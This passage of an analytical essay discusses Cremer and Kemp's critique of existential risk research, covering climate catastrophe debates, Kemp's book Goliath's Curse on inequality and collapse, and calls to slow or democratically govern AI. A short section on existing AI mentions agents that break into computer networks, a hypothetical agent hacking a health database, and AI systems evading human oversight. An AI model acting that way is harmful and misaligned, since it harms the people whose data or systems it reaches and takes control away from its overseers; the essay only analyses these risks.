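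The article gives four reasons for concern. First, climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in all five great mass extinctions. Second, it could directly trigger other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. Third, it could put countries under several strains at once, such as lost land, hunger and economic damage, until their systems fail together, as banks did in 2007–2008. Fourth, it could leave humanity less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

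The historical reason is the weakest, and the authors urge care with premodern cases because modern trade can move food to where harvests have failed. The point about recovery is harder to dismiss because it does not require climate change to cause the disaster. Proof that warming alone could not end civilisation would not refute it.

About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. "Climate Endgame" projects that this number would rise to about 2 billion around 2070 under medium-high emissions and population growth. The projection counts the people exposed to such heat, but doesn't account for their vulnerability or what governments do, both of which affect how many would die or move. The paper also cites a study of the four largest maize-producing regions, in which the yearly chance of production losses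 above 10% rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

The research agenda has four strands: extreme long-term states of the Earth system, routes to mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and "integrated catastrophe assessments" that combine the first three with other global dangers. One suggestion is to take complex models that economists built to understand the financial crisis and test them against standard disaster scenarios. The paper also called for a special report on catastrophic climate change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports had covered the subject.

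### Is high warming neglected?

The claim that researchers neglect high warming rests largely on counts of how often IPCC reports mention different temperatures. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with the probability of each level of warming if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million. Warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but accounted for little more than a tenth of the mentions. A follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, found that only 14% of the temperatures mentioned in the sixth and latest round of reports were above 2°C.

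Halstead objected to counting mentions of temperatures. Most studies of climate impacts use a very high emissions scenario called RCP8.5, which implies about 4.3°C of warming by 2100, and a search for temperatures misses many of these studies. He thought the reports mentioned 1.5°C and 2°C so often because those are the targets in the Paris Agreement. Jehn answered that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the last two rounds of reports, while the shift in the temperatures mentioned was much bigger. Another commenter suggested checking how many of the low temperatures appear next to words about policy targets. Jehn liked the idea and said he would look into it.

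Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie made a similar case in a critical letter in PNAS in October 2022, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophes, but found that RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, accounted for roughly half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that a scenario describes only emissions, and that using one is not the same as assessing extreme risks.

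Both sides are partly right about what research has neglected. "Severely neglected", the phrase in Jehn and Kemp's first study, is wrong for the direct impacts of 3°C to 4°C, though Halstead said he would have accepted it for warming above 5°C. But a study of maize yields under RCP8.5 does not show how failed harvests, debt and war might combine. *Climate Endgame* has better evidence that such combinations are neglected, a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health in which only 9% discussed more extreme health effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. That review is dated, since it mostly covers work up to 2013.

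### Implausible emissions and possible catastrophes

Burgess and colleagues also objected to the scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people. The scenario assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy, which they considered implausible. They thought a more realistic high-end path would bring 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. They cited economic projections of damage worth about 2% to 15% of world output, with income per person more than doubling in most countries even in a pessimistic scenario.

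Kemp and colleagues conceded that the higher emissions paths now looked unlikely. They argued that temperatures could still rise as far if the Earth system reacted more strongly than expected, or could do so later if emissions continued for longer. They also had little faith in the economic models. The concession matters for their projection, which assumes rapid population growth and 2.8°C of warming by around 2070. On the path their critics prefer, that warming would probably come later.

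Their more interesting reply was that catastrophe does not require very high warming. They listed five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth system's reaction, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human response. They wrote that if each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe overall. The arithmetic is correct (0.99⁵ is about 0.95), but it assumes that failure in any one layer is enough to cause catastrophe. High emissions are not a catastrophe if the climate reacts mildly and societies cope. If all five layers had to fail, independently, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The layers are linked, so the true chance is somewhere between these two figures, and the 99% is itself only an assumption. The calculation therefore illustrates how risks can accumulate but is not a useful estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

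Burgess and colleagues also warned that exaggerated fears can justify bad policy. They cited China's one-child policy, which drew on fears of overpopulation, and Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertilisers in 2021. Cremer and Kemp had made nearly the same argument against Bostrom's article on surveillance. Kemp and his co-authors replied that studying a danger does not commit anyone to a dictatorial remedy, and that research on nuclear winter had helped the disarmament movement. Bostrom could make the first point too, so Kemp's better defence is that *Climate Endgame* recommended public deliberation over its findings, whereas Bostrom had discussed mass surveillance as a possible solution.

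Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) replied to three other letters. Ilan Kelman wanted more attention to older research and thought the article used ideas such as tipping points uncritically. *Reply to Kelman* answered that the article was a "perspectives piece" and had never aimed to be a full review. Avit Bhowmik and two co-authors feared that studying catastrophe would make it seem inevitable and lead to paralysis. *Reply to Bhowmik et al* found no strong evidence for this and noted that worry is a good predictor of support for climate action, although reviews of fearful and hopeful messages have mixed results. J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig doubted that the slow, consensus-bound IPCC was the right body for the job. *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* partly agreed, but defended the IPCC's legitimacy and rejected undemocratic planning for measures such as forced relocation.

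### Estimates of climate risk since 2022

Halstead published his own assessment in the same month as *Climate Endgame*. He expected about 2.7°C of warming on current policies, with roughly a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. He could not get the direct risk of extinction above one in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk, mainly through war between great powers, was also around one in 100,000, and he struggled to push it above one in 1,000. He admitted that research on many of the inputs barely exists, so his low estimate of indirect risk has the same weakness that Cremer and Kemp see in high estimates of AI risk.

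The philosopher David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thought that leading effective altruists exaggerated existential risks in general. He took Ord's climate estimate as his first example and drew on Halstead's work to argue that it was too high. He also put the probability of an AI catastrophe much lower than a prominent report by Joseph Carlsmith did. Thorstad shares Kemp's distrust of the AI estimates, but he applied the same standard to climate change and reached a different conclusion from Kemp.

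In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk was falling, because of progress on emissions and because better knowledge of climate sensitivity had made extreme warming seem less likely. Researchers designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models have since dropped the old highest path as implausible. Some commentators overstate this good news. Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* puts most worst-case estimates for 2100 at 3°C or less, but the range for even Burgess and colleagues' preferred path reaches 3.5°C.

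Research on tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in ways that are hard to reverse, has been less reassuring. A 2022 study by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues found that warming above 1.5°C could trigger several of them. In October 2025 the *Global Tipping Points Report*, which Lenton led, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point. Losing the reefs would be terrible for the people who depend on them, but it would fall far short of human extinction. Very high warming looks less likely than it did in 2022, and the argument that moderate warming could lead to catastrophe still depends on chains of social failure that nobody has convincingly measured.

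### AI systems that now exist

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp wrote that stories about AI risk relied on assumptions about "a system that has never been built". This is now out of date for part of the risk. Companies sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well such systems can attack simulated computer networks.

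Researchers can now measure how often a model breaks into a network and what conditions it needs, which is much closer to the evidence Cremer and Kemp wanted. Their complaint that the field treats AI as one hazard still applies, because skill at hacking and a tendency to evade human oversight are different dangers that call for different remedies. Their four-part method also works for AI. If an agent broke into a government health database, the agent would be the hazard, but the harm would also depend on whose records the database held, how weak its defences were and how quickly officials warned the people affected.

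None of this shows that AI could cause human extinction. To do so, an AI would have to turn its access to computer networks into a way of killing people everywhere, and keep going while governments and companies tried to stop it. Hacking tests cover only an early part of this process, and they measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it has lasting aims of its own. Ord's one-in-ten estimate is still a personal judgement, although he could now support the first steps of his argument with measurements that did not exist when he wrote the book.

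## Goliath's Curse and the control of dangerous technology

If advanced AI could kill everyone, one obvious response is to stop building it. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that the field hardly considered this. Ord ranked AI as the largest risk of the coming century, yet in *The Precipice* he recommended research on making it safe and did not recommend delaying it or putting it under democratic control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, then gave policymakers much the same advice.

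Cremer and Kemp suspected existential risk studies of technological determinism, the belief that people can do little to change the course of technology. They cited Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which is that all important basic capabilities will eventually be developed if technological development does not stop. But this conjecture allows for the possibility that development could stop. Their better evidence is military-economic adaptationism, a subtler view that countries that refuse a powerful technology lose to countries that adopt it, so somebody will almost certainly build it.

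They also noticed that the field was often more willing to stop risky biology than AI. One example is gain-of-function experiments, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. They suspected that the field spared AI because its vision of the future depends on AI. That may be part of the reason, but gain-of-function work is also much easier to stop because few laboratories do it and hardly anyone makes money from it.

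The field's values don't explain the reluctance very well either. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which Cremer and Kemp count among the clearest statements of the techno-utopian approach, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. A permanent halt would be a catastrophe by his definition, but a pause of a few decades would sacrifice almost none of the future's value. Anyone who shared his ethics and still opposed a pause probably thought it was impossible or would backfire.

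### Bans and the order of inventions

Cremer and Kemp's main example of successful restraint is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. The example shows that states can give up a weapon, but this one was easy to give up because it was a poor weapon. The treaty also permits peaceful uses, and several countries still seed clouds for rain. Biological weapons are a harder test. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then ran a huge secret programme.

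Bostrom and Ord prefer differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The best argument for it is that it can start without everyone's agreement. A single funder can speed up work on vaccines, whereas a ban works only if nearly every capable country keeps to it. If the dangerous technology arrives anyway, people will at least have some protection.

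Rubi had complained that the paper passed over this case. Cremer and Kemp do discuss the idea, and ask why fine-tuning the speed of many linked technologies worldwide should be easier than banning some of them. That is a good question for someone who wants to control all these technologies, but it doesn't apply to a funder who only wants to speed up vaccines.

Their stronger objection is that nobody can reliably predict years ahead which inventions will be safe. AI has since provided an example. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This made chatbots better behaved and also much easier to sell.

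### Emergency powers and citizens' assemblies

Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments would do in the name of preventing extinction. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide it from scrutiny. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Nuclear weapons had already given the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack and had brought new levels of military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the disaster's severity. This correlation does not prove that the powers caused the extra deaths, since badly run governments may both use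 more of them and handle disasters poorly.

This is why Bostrom's work on a "vulnerable world" and a passage on pre-emptive action in his 2002 article alarmed them. In that passage, he imagined a country deciding, outside any treaty, to develop nanobots capable of destroying the biosphere, and argued that other countries must treat the decision as an act of aggression.

A ban on dangerous AI would also need enforcement, so the Stomp Reflex is a problem for the policy that Cremer and Kemp prefer. How serious the problem is depends on what inspectors have to monitor. Training the largest AI models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, so monitoring them would require far less intrusion than checking that nobody is making a pathogen at home.

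As a democratic safeguard, they want the field to put its policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would bear the risks. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they argue that such groups also make better decisions than a few experts, a claim they base partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

In Hong and Page's best-known model, from 2004, simple computer agents search a ring of random numbers for the highest one. Each agent has a few fixed step lengths, moves whenever one of them leads to a higher number, and stops when none does. In a group, the next agent continues from where the last one got stuck. The best individual agents tend to use similar steps and get stuck in the same places, so a randomly chosen group can find higher numbers than a group of the best.

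The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the accompanying theorem is close to trivial because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. One of them is that some agent can always improve on any answer short of the best. Patrick Grim and colleagues reported in 2019 that the advantage of diversity depends on how random the numbers are. On smoother problems, where skill carries over from one case to the next, the best performers can do better than a diverse group. More seriously, all the agents agree on which number is higher, so the model leaves out disagreement about which futures are better, which is largely why Cremer and Kemp want assemblies.

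Cremer and Kemp also argue, without relying on the theorem, that democracy limits the risks a small elite can impose, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that might kill them. They point out that democracies prevent famines and that the public has little appetite for using nuclear weapons. This argument is fairly persuasive for dangers to the living, but weaker for dangers to future people, who, as Ord pointed out, have no vote. Suppose an AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing ageing. Many people in their eighties might reasonably vote to build it, even though it could prevent all later generations from being born.

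Frightened voters can also support the measures that Cremer and Kemp fear. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, for example. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp described an "authoritarian impulse" that makes threatened people more obedient to strongmen. Random selection and careful deliberation might weaken this impulse, but the hardest test would be an assembly held during a real emergency.

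### How a Goliath forms

Cremer and Kemp had complained that the field rarely examined why people create dangerous technologies. Kemp offers an answer in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), starting with the first states about 5,000 years ago.

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking that the people at the top enforce with violence. Kemp calls a society built from several such hierarchies a Goliath. In Rome, for example, emperors ruled subjects, masters ruled slaves and men ruled women. Kemp avoids the word "civilisation" because he considers it propaganda for societies that practised slavery and human sacrifice. The name "Goliath" suits his argument because the biblical Goliath was a violent Bronze Age giant who was surprisingly easy to kill.

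Kemp thinks hierarchy of this kind is a late development. Nomadic foragers have ways of restraining would-be rulers, from ridicule and exile to execution. He relies on a survey of about 3,000 Stone Age skeletons from some 400 sites. Only one site, Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, showed clear signs of mass violence. This is evidence against constant warfare, though many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone.

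Three "Goliath fuels" changed this:

- **Lootable resources** are goods that people can easily see, steal and store. Grain ripens in plain view at a known time and keeps for years. Yams and bananas do not keep, which Kemp thinks is why Papua New Guinea farmed for thousands of years without producing a state.
- **Monopolisable weapons** are ones that a small group can keep to itself. Bronze axes and swords gave their owners a large advantage over people with wood and stone.
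- **Caged land** is land that people cannot easily leave. Desert hemmed in the farmers of the Nile, so they could not walk away from a ruler they disliked.

The fuels explain why domination became possible. Kemp attributes the wish to dominate to a few "darker angels" of human nature, chiefly the desire for status, which is strongest in people with narcissistic or psychopathic traits. Power then makes its holders less empathetic.

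Independent research by the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali supports the point about grain. They found that the advantage of cereals over root crops predicts hierarchy better than the productivity of the land does. Hawaii may be a counterexample, because the archaeologist Patrick Kirch argues that states formed there on taro and sweet potato. Kemp could answer that islands are caged land. But Wismayer writes in *Humanity's Endgame*, a November 2025 profile of Kemp, that Kemp believes a state can grow from any one of the fuels or from a combination. This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute.

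### Inequality and collapse

The curse in the title is that Goliaths undermine themselves. Wealth buys political influence, and influence brings more wealth, so inequality tends to grow. Kemp then draws on Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin to argue that the elite grows until there are too few high positions to go round, and its members fight over them while everyone else gets poorer. Rulers conquer more distant land and work their mines harder, for smaller and smaller returns. A narrow ruling group also makes worse decisions, partly because its members are the last to suffer from them. Eventually the society collapses under a drought, an epidemic or an invasion that a healthier one would have survived.

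One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey that remained strikingly equal for about 1,000 years. Wismayer reports that a standard measure of inequality then doubled in three centuries, and that people had left within a few more.

If extreme inequality causes societies to collapse, it should be rarer in those that survive. On The Great Simplification, Kemp said that late Rome was about three-quarters of the way to the highest inequality theoretically possible, and that a study of 48 societies had found a similar average. If Rome was typical, its inequality cannot by itself explain why it fell when it did. Kemp has better evidence in studies by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who found that more inclusive ancient societies coped better with abrupt climate changes.

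Kemp uses "collapse" only when several power structures, such as the government, the economy and the population, break down together. He thinks ordinary people often benefited from collapse. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and they began to grow taller again after the empire fell. Some of the gains went only to survivors, as when wages rose after the Black Death because labour was scarce. The eight-centimetre figure also depends on projecting an old trend forward for centuries.

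Kemp's modern example is Somalia, where he says maternal mortality fell by 30% and extreme poverty by 20% in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991. But the famine of 1991–1992 killed around 200,000 people or more.

Kemp expects a global collapse to be harsher than earlier collapses. An August 2025 Irish Times review describes his image of a ladder whose rungs break off once people have climbed past them. A Roman peasant could go on farming without Rome, but most people today depend on distant supplies of food, fuel and medicine. People would also have nowhere unaffected to flee to, and the failing states would have nuclear weapons. In Resilience's *Remember David* (2026), Chris Smaje considers it a strength of Kemp's argument that it recognizes that individual societies now collapse less often while the risk of one general collapse rises.

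This is plausible, but ancient cases cannot settle it. Global trade spreads shocks, but it also brings in food when a local harvest fails. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025) quotes Kemp's more hopeful suggestion that a deep collapse "could provide fertile soil for democracy".

### What the dataset counts

Kemp built a dataset called MOROS ("Mortality of States") and used it alongside Seshat, a large databank of past societies. Published case counts differ, partly because they include different things.

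| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 440 | Penguin Random House | "Societal lifespans" over 5,000 years |
| Roughly 440 | Kemp on The Great Simplification | States in the initial MOROS set, most of which did not collapse |
| 324 | The Irish Times | "Case studies" |
| 300 | Wismayer | States in MOROS |
| Roughly 150 | Kemp on The Great Simplification | Crises and collapses in a database related to Seshat |
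| A couple of dozen | Kemp on The Great Simplification | Societies he studied in depth |

The figure of 324 is probably the number of premodern states in an earlier analysis that Marten Scheffer led and Kemp co-authored, and 300 may be the same figure rounded down. That analysis found that a state's risk of ending rises for about its first 200 years and then stays high.

For each state, Kemp collected the best available estimates of when it began and ended, and the reasons scholars have given for its end. States that left few traces are easy to miss, and many of them were probably short-lived, so the average lifespan of 326 years that Kilian quotes from the book may be too high. The hundreds of lifespans support the claim that states become more fragile with age, but they do not show that inequality makes societies collapse, because a state's end is often just a conquest or a new dynasty.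 For the claim about inequality, Kemp relies mainly on a much smaller number of crises and detailed histories.

### Juries, wealth limits and the reviews

Kemp's remedies reverse the process that he thinks created Goliaths. Randomly selected citizens would oversee governments and companies. Corporations would pay for the damage they cause, and nobody could own more than $10 million. "Data unions" would bargain over the sale of personal data, making it harder to loot. More open borders and less surveillance would make land less caged.

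Kemp likes to imagine a jury deciding whether to hold the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945. Some physicists had raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere, and Germany had already surrendered. He told Wismayer that 100 random Americans would "almost certainly" have said no. That claim is too confident. The physicists' calculations had made ignition look extremely unlikely, the war with Japan was still going on, and in a Gallup poll that August 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. A jury that heard all the evidence beforehand might have answered differently from the people polled.

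Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast, raised the problem that juries are small and the dangers are global. Kemp replied that countries already choose representatives for millions of people, and could choose them by lottery instead. That works within a country, but it does not explain how a jury in one country would restrain a rival state that had no jury.

The strongest praise from specialists comes in endorsements. Penguin's *Luke Kemp* page quotes the historian Walter Scheidel, who had "always hoped someone would write" such a book, and the archaeologist Eric Cline, who recommends it as a guide to present dangers. These are weak evidence that the theory is right, because endorsements are meant to sell books and Kemp builds partly on Scheidel's research on inequality.

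Reviewers from outside archaeology have preferred the book's history to its remedies. Smaje, a writer on small-scale farming, admired how Kemp praises Jared Diamond while quietly refuting most of Diamond's account of collapse. The Irish Times reviewer found the book better at diagnosis than at prescription and called its solutions "far too vague". A hostile columnist in Scoop dismissed them as "progressive boilerplate". Kemp's proposed $10 million limit on wealth is specific, but he is much less clear about how to get the people with power to accept it.

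### Kemp on AI since 2021

In 2021, Cremer and Kemp blamed dangerous technologies on "Agents of Doom": military-industrial complexes, giant technology firms and powerful states. Kemp named much the same culprits four years later. On The Great Simplification, he said he would not work for OpenAI or any other "agent of doom". He harshly criticized Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for putting the chance of catastrophe at 25% and building the technology anyway. Kemp doesn't have to trust that estimate to make this criticism, which is about whether Amodei acts on his own beliefs.

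Companies that build dangerous technology usually defend themselves by saying that someone less careful would build it instead. Kemp expressed his disgust by comparing this to the reasoning of concentration camp guards, but the comparison does not show that the defence is wrong. That depends on whether a company that drops out slows the race or only loses its influence over it.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp also describes how AI could entrench power without killing anyone. In what he calls the "Silicon Goliath", data is the new lootable resource, autonomous weapons are the new bronze swords and mass surveillance is the new cage. He considers self-inflicted collapse the most likely future and the Silicon Goliath a serious alternative. His next book will be about surveillance.

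The book's published extracts and Kemp's 2025 interviews show no sign that he has changed his mind about AI. He still blames the people who build it and wants democratic control, and El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now* lists regulating AI among his prescriptions. He says he once half believed that an elected dictator might be the way to deal with climate change, but that researching the book made him more hopeful about people.

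Kemp's theory does bring him closer to the determinists, however. He argues that Goliaths spread because they were better at war, and that societies unwilling to exploit people and nature lost out. This closely resembles the competitive pressure that he and Cremer questioned in 2021, but he thinks people can change the institutions that compete. He cites experiments in which ordinary people usually avoid ruining a shared resource once they can talk to each other. Yet he rates a democratic escape from Goliath as the least likely of his three futures. He is therefore about as pessimistic about stopping dangerous technology as many of the people he criticised, but he thinks it is worth attempting.

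### The later turn towards slowing AI

Support for slowing AI has since grown among people worried about extinction. In December 2022, the AI researcher Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which argued that people in her field had dismissed the option too quickly. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, one of the donor-funded organisations that Cremer and Kemp had listed, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In October 2025, it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

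The second condition is close to what Cremer and Kemp had asked for, but there is no good evidence that they caused the change. ChatGPT came out about three weeks before Grace's essay, and rapid progress in AI is a simpler explanation.

Amodei has moved in this direction too. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Kemp's objection to AI companies would apply even to a much longer delay, because Anthropic chose this one itself and could end it without asking anyone outside the company.
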